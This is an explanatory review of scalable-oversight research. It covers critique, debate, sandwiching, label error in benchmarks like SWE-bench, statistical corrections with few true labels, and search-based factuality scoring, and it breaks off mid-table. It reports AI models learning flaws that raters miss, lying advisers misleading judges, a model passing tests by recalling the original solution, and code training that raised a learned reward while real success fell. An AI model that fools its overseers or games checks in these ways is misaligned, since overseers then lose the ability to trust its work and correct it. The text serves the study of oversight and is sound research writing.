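# Partially verifiable tasks as test beds for the oversight of increasingly capable AI

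## Background: checking AI work that people cannot easily judge

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate alone. These methods usually use AI to help with the supervision. They are hard to test because researchers need the right answers to find out whether a method works, and the tasks that call for such methods are mostly those where right answers are hard to get. Partially verifiable tasks may offer a way around this problem. They have a true answer, but getting it may be costly or slow, and what researchers get may be incomplete or uncertain. For example, nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known.

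Language models need better supervision because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model trained this way may learn to give answers that look good to its raters but contain systematic flaws. Training does not discourage a flaw that raters overlook, and it encourages the flaw if it makes the answer more convincing.

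Data from OpenAI suggest that people can miss faults even on easy work. Paid raters looked for faults in short summaries written by a model. Raters working alone found fault with 54% of the summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Raters who also saw eight model-written criticisms found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Some of the extra complaints were trivial, so the drop in ratings may overstate what the unaided raters had missed.

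Progress in AI makes the problem worse. Jan Leike observes in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that models take on harder tasks with each advance, but people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. At some point, training by human approval should start to fail. The "capability gap" is how much more able the overseen system is than the overseer, meaning the person, model or combination of both that judges its output. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become more difficult as this gap widens, and conclude that Google DeepMind cannot rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated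 among those reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Critique, recursive reward modelling and debate

Most proposals for scalable oversight use one AI system to help a person judge another system's work. In critique, a model reads an output and points out possible flaws, which the person confirms or rejects. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, as bugs in a program usually are.

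Recursive reward modelling repeats this step. People first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate unaided. They then use it to help evaluate harder tasks, and train the next assistant on those evaluations. Leike regards knowing when to trust the assistant as a central unsolved problem, because after a few rounds it does work that no person can evaluate directly.

In debate, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and a human judge decides which side made the better case. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge should only have to follow the dispute, not solve the whole problem. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), even when the verdict is correct, a debater can frame true evidence in a way that sways the judge's later decisions.

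All three methods assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike gives the example of sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level. Saunders and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If a person is like a computer with limited time, a model that imitates people can learn to solve only the problems people can solve, while a model that people grade can also learn to solve problems whose solutions they can check. In the idealised version, each further round of debate or recursive reward modelling would extend the range of problems a model can learn to solve by one more level.

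The comparison assumes that a person can settle the small questions that remain at the bottom, which is not always true. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Checking it raises complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

### Producing, recognising and explaining

How much a model can help an overseer depends on three abilities that Saunders and colleagues distinguish. Generation is producing a good answer, discrimination is telling good answers from bad, and critique is explaining to a person what is wrong with a bad one. For example, someone may be able to smile naturally for a photograph and see at once that another person's smile is forced, but be unable to explain what gives it away.

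Saunders and colleagues compare the three by asking how good an answer each ability yields:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- D, for discrimination, is the quality obtained when the model writes several answers (two, in their main tests) and its own discriminator picks the best.
- C, for critique, is the quality obtained when the model criticises each of those answers, a person decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are, and the answer with the least serious fault wins.

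The generator–discriminator–critique gaps are the differences between these scores. The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C, so GD = GC + CD. The GD gap measures how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them. The model's critiques convey the GC part of this advantage to a person, but not the CD part.

The CD gap matters most for oversight. If it grew as models became more capable, models would detect more and more faults that their critiques failed to convey, and an overseer who depended on those critiques would miss them. If the GC gap were negative, a model could write good answers without being able to show a person why worse ones were worse, and training on its critiques would let persuasive but faulty answers through. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, the gaps varied from task to task, with no clear sign that the CD gap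 closes as models grow.

All these measurements depend on someone knowing which answer is actually better. To judge their summaries, Saunders and colleagues had only the opinions of the same kind of raters whose mistakes they were studying.

### Why oversight is hard to test

Leike says that a task for measuring progress should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to evaluate directly, and have a known answer so that researchers can tell whether the assistance helped. These requirements are hard to meet together, because if people cannot evaluate a real task, it is unclear where the known answer would come from.

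The experiments of Saunders and colleagues show the conflict between using realistic tasks and having answers that can be checked. Their summaries were real text, but they list "lack of ground truth" among the limitations. A misleading criticism of a good summary could look just like a sound criticism of a poor one, and raters who compared criticisms agreed only about 75% of the time. The task was also too easy for help to make much difference, since it took a person ten minutes at most. They ran a second set of tests on artificial problems, such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. A short program could always supply the right answer to these problems, but people don't need an AI assistant to check a sum. For future work, they suggest harder tasks that still have more objective answers, such as programming, mathematics, cryptic crosswords and questions about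 whole books.

Researchers can create a task with a known answer by planting a flaw in a response. Leike describes a randomised trial in which researchers take a real response from a model, have a person or another model introduce a subtle flaw, and show evaluators either the original or the flawed version. Some evaluators work alone and others with an assistant, and the researchers count how often each group finds the flaw. Saunders and colleagues had run a similar test on summaries that people wrote to mislead. Their evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with model-written critiques.

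That is good evidence that critiques help with planted flaws. It is weaker evidence that they help with the flaws that arise when a model has learned to please its raters, since those may be of a kind nobody would think to plant. A member of Leike's audience also objected that editing a response may leave traces, and an assistant could learn to detect the editing instead of the error. Leike accepted the point and left open how serious the problem would be in practice.

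### Sandwiching and its ceiling

Another way to get a known answer is to rely on people who know more than the overseers. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first attempt to test it. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants must get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, including anything they have already written. When the participants are satisfied, the experts score the result. The researchers then revise the method and try again, hoping to find one that succeeds at the first attempt without expert correction.

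Cotra gives the example of medical advice. People with no medical training, who could not consult a doctor or the medical literature, would try to make a language model give only sound advice. Doctors would then judge how well they had done.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each story. The average scores were as follows.

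| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

The people and the model together did better than either alone, which shows that the design is workable. The trial was small, with only four participants per task in the final figures, after the researchers removed one person from each group who had outscored the model without help and so did not fit the design. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of advanced AI would not. Even the group's most confident answers on the exam questions were right only 81% of the time.

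This trial used ordinary conversation with the model, which Bowman and colleagues intended as a baseline for more elaborate protocols to improve on. So far, that has been difficult. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people given additional structured assistance did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. The model was already highly accurate, which left less room for the assistance to help.

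Sandwiching is limited because it has no better standard than the experts' evaluation. Leike notes that it works only for tasks where there are experts one can trust. Once a model surpasses them, one can no longer tell which is mistaken when model and expert disagree, and an experiment that scores every such disagreement against the model will reward overseers for repeating the experts' errors. As AI improves, sandwiching therefore becomes impossible on more tasks, starting with those where models are strongest.

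*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) considers what happens when people can no longer verify a complete answer to a difficult question. In many subjects, they could still confirm a short proof that the answer is wrong, such as a counterexample to a general claim. This does not establish that an unrefuted answer is correct, since it may contain an error that nobody has found.

### From arithmetic to the strategy memo

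A wide range of tasks falls between the fully checkable and the purely judged. A task is fully checkable if a program can mark its answers immediately, with little effort and almost no error. It is purely judged if the only standard is evaluators' opinion. Six examples illustrate the range in between.

| Task | Source of the true answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A calculator, at once | Almost nothing |
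| Code with unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its output) | Running the tests, within seconds or minutes | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |
| A report full of facts | Looking up each claim, at a cost in labour | Omissions, emphasis and claims on which sources conflict |
| A forecast | The event itself, after days or years | Whether a stated probability was reasonable, given a single outcome |
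| A research claim | Repeating the analysis or the experiment | Whether a failed repetition refutes the claim or was itself faulty |
| A strategy memo | None: people weigh its arguments | What would have happened under different advice |

The order of the middle rows is approximate. A forecast has a more definite answer than a report, but nobody can check it until the outcome is known, whereas a team with enough time and money could check the report today.

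Tasks within a single subject can also fall at different points on the range. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts mathematics and software, where solvers and tests can check answers quickly and cheaply, with uses in healthcare and business that need expert raters or a large model as judge. That contrast fits typical cases, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which calls tasks that allow partial checking "semi-verifiable", draws the line by evaluation procedure rather than by field. Within medicine, for example, it is easy to score an exam question that has an answer key but hard to score advice to a particular patient.

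A task can be easy to oversee even when no one can state a rule for checking it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can easily say whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to specify how they know. They worry about work that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a large body of evidence shows an AI system to be safe. For some of this work, an outcome would settle the matter, but waiting for it could be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that such tasks are difficult partly because they lack safe feedback from outcomes.

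A test of oversight needs a task that people need help judging and a way to score the overseer, and neither end of the range therefore provides both. Researchers can score an overseer exactly on arithmetic, but no one needs help with it. People clearly need help judging a strategy memo, but researchers have nothing to score the overseer against. Partially verifiable tasks come closer to meeting all three of Leike's requirements at once. Researchers can have overseers judge a forecast before the event, or a research claim before anyone has repeated the experiment, and later compare their verdicts with the truth. Forecasts have the further advantage that the truth does not come from an expert, so the score would still be valid if a model were better than every expert.

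It is still unclear whether partially verifiable tasks can connect evidence from tasks that are easy to check with evidence from tasks that people cannot easily judge. If a protocol improved oversight of tested code, factual reports and forecasts for the same reason each time, that would be some evidence that it would also help with a strategy memo. If the benefit shrank as correct answers became slower and more expensive to obtain, that would be evidence against it.

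## Measuring an overseer when the truth is costly, late or partly wrong

Researchers score an overseer by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are recorded answers to questions such as whether a claim is true or whether a change to a program fixes a bug. These labels can be wrong, and some ways of producing them are much better than others.

### Five properties of a reference label

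Labels differ in five ways that affect how far one can trust a score:

- Cost is the money and labour that one label takes.
- Delay is the time that passes before the label exists.
- Coverage is how much of what matters about the work the label reflects.
- Error rate is how often the label is wrong about what it does cover.
- Resistance is how well the label keeps its meaning when search or training pushes a system towards favourable labels.

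Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use a similar but shorter list: a check should be accurate, cheap and robust under optimisation. They argue that such checks exist today only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Delay and coverage should be listed separately because a label can be cheap and accurate but arrive years late or answer only part of the question.

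| Source of the label | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Error rate | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Low | Seconds or minutes | Only the behaviour they exercise | Higher than people assume | Weak if the system can see or recall the expected solution |
| The outcome of an event | Low | Days to years | The exact question asked | Low | Strong, unless the system can influence the event |
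| An expert's verdict | High | Hours to weeks | Broad | Often substantial | Weak against persuasive mistakes |
| A repeated experiment | High | Months | One claim | Substantial | Fairly strong |
| A planted flaw | Low | None | Only that flaw | Low | Weak if the editing leaves traces |

These ratings are rough, but no row has a good rating in every column. Looking up who won an election takes almost no effort and rarely leaves any doubt, but nobody can do it before the vote.

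### Label error in software tests

Code with unit tests is the usual example of work that a program can check at once. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of an issue and the code as it was before developers fixed it. The model passes if its change makes the hidden tests succeed. The original developers wrote most of these tests for their own solution. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 older problems. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI dropped those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

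This did not remove all the faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not specify. One description covered a single issue, but the original developers had fixed three together and their tests covered all three.

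OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review 31 AI-written changes that the tests had rejected. The maintainers found wrongly rejected work on only 1 of 27 issues. That sample was small and came from three projects, so the two results do not contradict each other. They show how much an estimate of label error depends on which labels one inspects.

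METR's main study was about coverage. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the change broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR doesn't take this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback.

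The maintainers' verdicts were more expensive than the tests and had better coverage, but they were also quite noisy. When METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68% before comparing them with the test results.

Faulty tests also lower resistance. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that writes correct code fails such a problem unless it has seen the original solution.

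OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but its users have also had to guard against cheating. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding each project's history from the model so that it cannot look up the solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. This time the errors ran in both directions, as some tests rejected correct work and others accepted incomplete work. Within the audit, a review by AI agents under human supervision marked 200 tasks as broken, while engineers marked 249.

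### What random label errors do to a score

The effect of label error on a score is easy to calculate if the errors are random. Take a yes/no question, such as whether a claim is true. The overseer is right with probability a, the label is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. The overseer's verdict matches the label when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also matches when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives

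observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

The table shows the result when 8% of labels are wrong.

| | Perfect labels | 8% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an overseer with true accuracy 90% | 90% | 83.6% |
| Score of an overseer with true accuracy 96% | 96% | 88.6% |
| Score of a perfect overseer | 100% | 92% |
| Labels per overseer to tell 90% from 96% | about 280 | about 730 |

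The last row comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If the overseers' expected scores are p₁ and p₂, and each judges a separate random sample of questions, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Label error raises n because it shrinks the measured gap between the overseers from 6 points to about 5 and moves both scores closer to 50%, where they vary more from sample to sample.

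Random errors do not change which overseer scores higher on average, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If the error rate e is known, the true accuracy can also be calculated as a = (score − e)/(1 − 2e). This correction removes the bias, but 730 labels are still needed. The corrected accuracy is also sensitive to e when overseers are good. A score of 88.6% implies a true accuracy of 94% if e is 6%, and 98% if e is 10%.

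If 8% of the labels are wrong at random, an overseer can score above 92% only by luck. One that does so on a large sample is probably reproducing errors in the labels.

### Errors that the overseer and the label share

Let j be the share of questions on which the overseer and the label are both wrong. They are both right on a share a − e + j, so in total they agree on

observed accuracy = a − e + 2j.

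With independent errors, j is (1 − a)e and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If j is larger than half of e, the score exceeds the overseer's true accuracy. In the earlier example, the two overseers have true accuracies of 90% and 96%, and 8% of the labels are wrong. If the weaker overseer repeats every label error, it scores 98%. The better overseer, whose errors are independent of the labels, still scores 88.6%, so the ranking is wrong and more data would only make researchers more confident in it.

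Shared errors are likely when AI models supply the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model used as a judge therefore overrated weaker models, because it marked their answers correct when they shared its mistakes. It underrated stronger models, because it could not credit their right answers to questions it got wrong.

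In the extreme case, the judge ranks the models in reverse order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge whose answers to yes/no questions are used to score several better models, each of which is right wherever the judge is right. These models disagree with the judge only where it is wrong. The best model corrects the most mistakes, so it disagrees most often and gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues also show that even a judge that is right 99% of the time about each of two models can misestimate either model's accuracy by one percentage point in either direction, and so can reverse a true difference of almost two points.

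AI judges' errors are correlated, which limits the benefit of using a panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), those ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. Mixing types of judge may not solve the problem, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

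The formula applies equally to people, and it also explains why expert labels can reward an overseer for repeating the experts' errors. Researchers can avoid this by taking labels from a source whose errors have unrelated causes, such as a measurement or the outcome of an event. Where such labels are expensive, researchers have to get as much information as they can from a few.

### Random audits

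The simplest way to save money is to find the truth for only a random sample of the questions an overseer has judged. If the sample has n questions and the overseer's true accuracy is a, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). With a true accuracy of 90% and a sample of 400 questions, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall within 3 points of the truth. The standard error is almost the same whether the overseer judged 10,000 questions or a million.

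The audit sample has to be random. Checking only the cases where the overseer and an existing label disagree reveals an error each time, since one of them must be wrong, but it misses every error they share. A random audit finds shared errors in proportion to how common they are. It also gives an estimate of e, which the correction for random label error requires.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few true ones

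An audit makes no use of the questions outside the sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the audit with cheap AI labels for all the other questions. Let s be 1 if the overseer's verdict matches the truth and 0 if it does not, and let s̃ be the same score according to the AI label. With n audited questions and N others, the estimate is

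accuracy = (average of s̃ over the N questions) + (average of s − s̃ over the n audited questions).

The second term measures how far the AI labels overstate or understate the overseer's accuracy, and adding it cancels their bias. This works no matter how poor the AI labels are, even if they share the overseer's errors, as long as the audited questions are a random sample and are labelled correctly.

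Suppose an overseer scores 88% against AI labels on 10,000 questions. On another 500, chosen at random and audited, it scores 87% against the AI labels and 84% against the truth. Scoring against the AI labels overstated its accuracy by 3 points on the audited questions, so its estimated accuracy overall is 88 − 3 = 85%.

Using the AI labels alongside the audit makes the estimate more precise. Its variance is Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n. The first term is tiny when N is large, and the second is small when the AI labels are usually right. If the AI score and the true score differ on 9% of the audited questions, the standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the audit alone. An audit alone would need about 710 questions to reach the same precision.

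Poor AI labels can make the AI-assisted estimate less precise than the audit alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by averaging the AI-assisted and audit-only estimates with the weights that minimise the variance. In the example, the best weight on the AI-assisted estimate is about two thirds. The result is 84.7%, as precise as an audit of about 820 questions. Most applications to AI evaluation assume that researchers choose the questions without regard to earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Researchers who use earlier results to decide what to audit next need a modified method.

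Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many true labels AI labels can replace. If ρ is the correlation between s and s̃, no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the effective number of true labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ² is about 0.41, so 500 true labels with an unlimited supply of AI labels could give an estimate no more precise than about 850 true labels would give alone. The researchers also prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the AI judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, so AI labels can then at best halve the number of true labels needed. On two common benchmarks, the reduction stayed below this limit except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

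The limit of one half does not hold where judging an answer is substantially easier than producing it. For instance, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system it judges, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. How much ground truth researchers need therefore depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it, which critique and debate also assume.

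### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no one can supply the true answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that span several specialisms. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's illness but can say that it is not a heart disease. Yin and colleagues show that such partial answers are enough to estimate a system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

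Each of the K options falls in one specialist's field. For every question, researchers choose a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have an ordinary label; otherwise, they have ruled out one wrong option. Because they chose the specialist at random, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be ruled out.

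Suppose the system answers correctly with probability A. When it is wrong, the option it chose has a 1/(K − 1) chance of being the one that the specialist ruled out. The share of questions on which the system chose a ruled-out option, h, is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1) on average, which gives

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)h.

If there are four options and the system chose the ruled-out one on 10% of questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option.

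Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the answer, so the method needs more labels to match the precision of ordinary ones. With K options and an accuracy of A, it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many. That is about 4 times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy. When Yin and colleagues had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, estimates from ruled-out options alone were very unstable, and combining them with a small number of ordinary labels gave better results. On medical abstracts with fewer categories, the combined estimate was 69.7%, against 70.4% from ordinary labels alone, and had a smaller standard error.

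These experiments confirm the arithmetic more than the reliability of specialists, because the researchers generated the ruled-out options from existing answer keys. Real specialists will sometimes exclude the right answer, and the factor K − 1 magnifies the effect of their mistakes on the estimate. If 5% of the exclusions in the four-option example were wrong, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 61%. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which a report or a strategy memo does not have. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. For example, engineers who do not know the cause of a fault may each be able to say that it did not start in their component.

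### Planted flaws and random assignment

Planted flaws give researchers labels that cost almost nothing. Leike proposes randomised controlled trials with "perturbed answers", in which researchers randomly assign who sees an altered response and who has an assistant. Apart from the assistant, the groups differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in detection rates can be attributed to the assistant. Detecting an effect as large as the one Saunders and colleagues found for critiques takes only about 110 evaluations per group, at the same power and significance level as before.

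The originals serve as a control for false alarms. An assistant that called every response flawed would help people find all the planted flaws but would be useless. However, nobody has certified the originals as faultless, so a complaint about one is not always a false alarm. This makes the label "not flawed" less certain than the label "flawed", which is almost always right in these trials.

The harder problem is that planted flaws may differ from natural ones, often by being too easy to find. A member of Leike's audience noticed that evaluators seemed to find the deliberate flaws in human-written summaries more easily than the natural flaws in AI-written ones, and Leike agreed that people tend to plant flaws that aren't hard to spot. He suggests having models plant subtler flaws, or having people plant many and keeping only those that other people miss. The second method ensures that the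 flaws are hard for unaided people to find, but it selects them by a rule unrelated to how a trained model goes wrong.

The difference between planted and natural flaws matters most when researchers estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose reviewers find 45% of the planted flaws in a set of reports, along with 9 natural ones. If natural flaws are just as likely to be found as planted ones, the reports contained about 20 natural flaws and 11 remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, there were about 40 and 31 remain. Researchers can't tell from the trial alone which case is true. They would need a sample of natural flaws found by a more thorough method, such as an expensive audit.

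### Whether a protocol rewards the truth

All of these methods measure how often an overseer is right. A developer who trains a model on an overseer's verdicts also needs to know which behaviour the verdicts reward, and accuracy can be a poor measure of that. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. Current models usually answer correctly in such tests, so this judge would be highly accurate. But the protocol provides no oversight, because a model that started to lie would be rewarded just as much.

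They propose to measure the agent score difference instead. Researchers run the protocol on a question with a known answer, once with an AI that argues for the true answer and once with an AI that argues for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI argued for. If these probabilities are p(true) and p(false), then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

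If the judge gives a truthful AI a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, since they come from separate conversations. A positive value means that the AI does better by telling the truth. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is zero.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school-level mathematics problems, with a small model as judge and more capable models arguing, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate rewarded truth the most. A protocol in which the judge questions a single AI adviser rewarded truth less than if the judge had relied on its own opinion, apparently because a lying adviser had more chances to mislead the judge during the conversation. They describe the experiment as a demonstration.

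The measure depends on how realistically the dishonest model lies. In these experiments, a model argues for the false answer because researchers told it to, and a model that had learned to deceive through training might do so differently and better. If a reference label is wrong, the honest and dishonest roles swap, so random label errors at rate e multiply the measured difference by 1 − 2e, just as they do the gap between two overseers.

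### What selection does to an imperfect check

The error rate of a check is usually an average over ordinary pieces of work. But developers use checks to select answers, and then the errors that matter most are the incorrect answers the check accepts. Suppose a check misjudges 8% of correct answers and 8% of incorrect ones, and a system keeps trying until the check accepts an answer. If half of the system's attempts are correct, 92% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 1% of attempts are correct because the problem is harder, the check accepts correct answers on 0.92% of attempts and incorrect answers on 7.92%, so only about 10% of the accepted answers are correct, even though the check's error rate is the same.

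Many checks give a score instead of a verdict. In best-of-N selection, a system produces N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar analyse the case where the check's score and the true quality both follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ. Measured in standard deviations above the average answer,

expected true quality of the selected answer = ρ × (expected highest score among N answers).

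True quality is the sum of a part proportional to the score and a part unrelated to it. Because answers are selected only by score, the unrelated part averages out to zero and the proportional part remains. The best of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. With a perfect check, the selected answer's true quality is above the mean by the same amounts. With a check whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the gains fall to 0.77 and 1.62, so choosing from 1,000 answers is barely better than choosing from 10 with a perfect check. For large N, matching a perfect check on N answers takes about N^(1/ρ²) answers, where ρ is the correlation, but this formula greatly overstates the number when N is small.

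In this model, a weak check slows progress but never reverses it. Real checks can reverse it, because their errors are not random noise. Reddy and Karmakar had a computer search for short programs that reproduce a hidden one. They measured a program's true quality by running it on eight test cases and taking the share it got right. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict that quality from surface features of the code, and used it as an imperfect check. When they selected programs by running them, true quality rose steadily from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When they used the imperfect check instead, predicted quality kept rising, but true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. By that point, the search was mostly finding programs that the check overrated.

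This decline does not always happen. In a much larger space of programs, true quality levelled off. Correlation was also a poor predictor of a check's benefit outside the bell-curve model. One check with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect check's benefit with 4,096 candidates. Language models that judged real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% with 32 candidates, because they were good at ranking the best answers. A check's benefit depends on how accurate it is among the answers it scores highest, and a random sample of ordinary answers contains few of those.

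When developers use a check to select answers, an audit of the check should therefore sample from the answers it selected. Developers can also use the audit's labels to repair the check. Reddy and Karmakar found that true results for the programs a check ranked highest improved it about ten times as efficiently as true results for random programs. They also trained a language model to write code, with a learned check as the reward. With a fixed check, the reward rose while the code's actual success in tests fell by 90%. When they kept updating the check with a 10% stream of real test results, actual success was six times as high as with the fixed check. It was also higher than when they used the same labelling budget for a language model's verdicts.

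## Long answers checked against search results

A long answer from a language model may contain dozens of factual claims, some true and some false. Anyone with a search engine can check one claim in a few minutes, but checking all of them takes hours. Researchers therefore have AI systems do most of the checking, and they use the verdicts to score and train models.

### From a response to a score

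Suppose a response about Marie Curie contains the sentence "She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and won a second one, in Chemistry, in 1911." The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the response into claims. A language model breaks the text into statements that each contain one piece of information, such as "She won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry".
2. Make each claim self-contained. The model replaces "She" with "Marie Curie", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful.
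3. Search. The system sends one or more queries to a search engine and collects short extracts from the results.
4. Rate. A language model compares the claim with the extracts and labels it supported or not supported.
5. Aggregate. A formula turns the labels into a score for the whole response.

The method grew out of *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check each claim against Wikipedia. They scored claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, and ChatGPT's was 58%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per response, so they also built an automatic version.

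SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced by Wei, Yang and colleagues in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which opened the method to almost any topic. A successor, *VERISCORE* (2024), extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions and advice. It is still used with newer models, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). All these systems look for outside evidence because a model's own memory is unreliable, though, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses, the ability to recognise a fact can differ from the ability to recall it.

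The share of supported claims is called precision. A model can raise it by saying very little, so Wei and colleagues combined it with a measure of how much the response covers. If S of a response's T claims are supported, then

precision P = S/T, recall R = min(1, S/K), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. A response with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80. If K is 64, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and its F1@64 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / (0.80 + 0.625), or about 0.70. The table compares this response with three others.

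| Response | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 supported claims, 10 unsupported | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 20 supported, none unsupported | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
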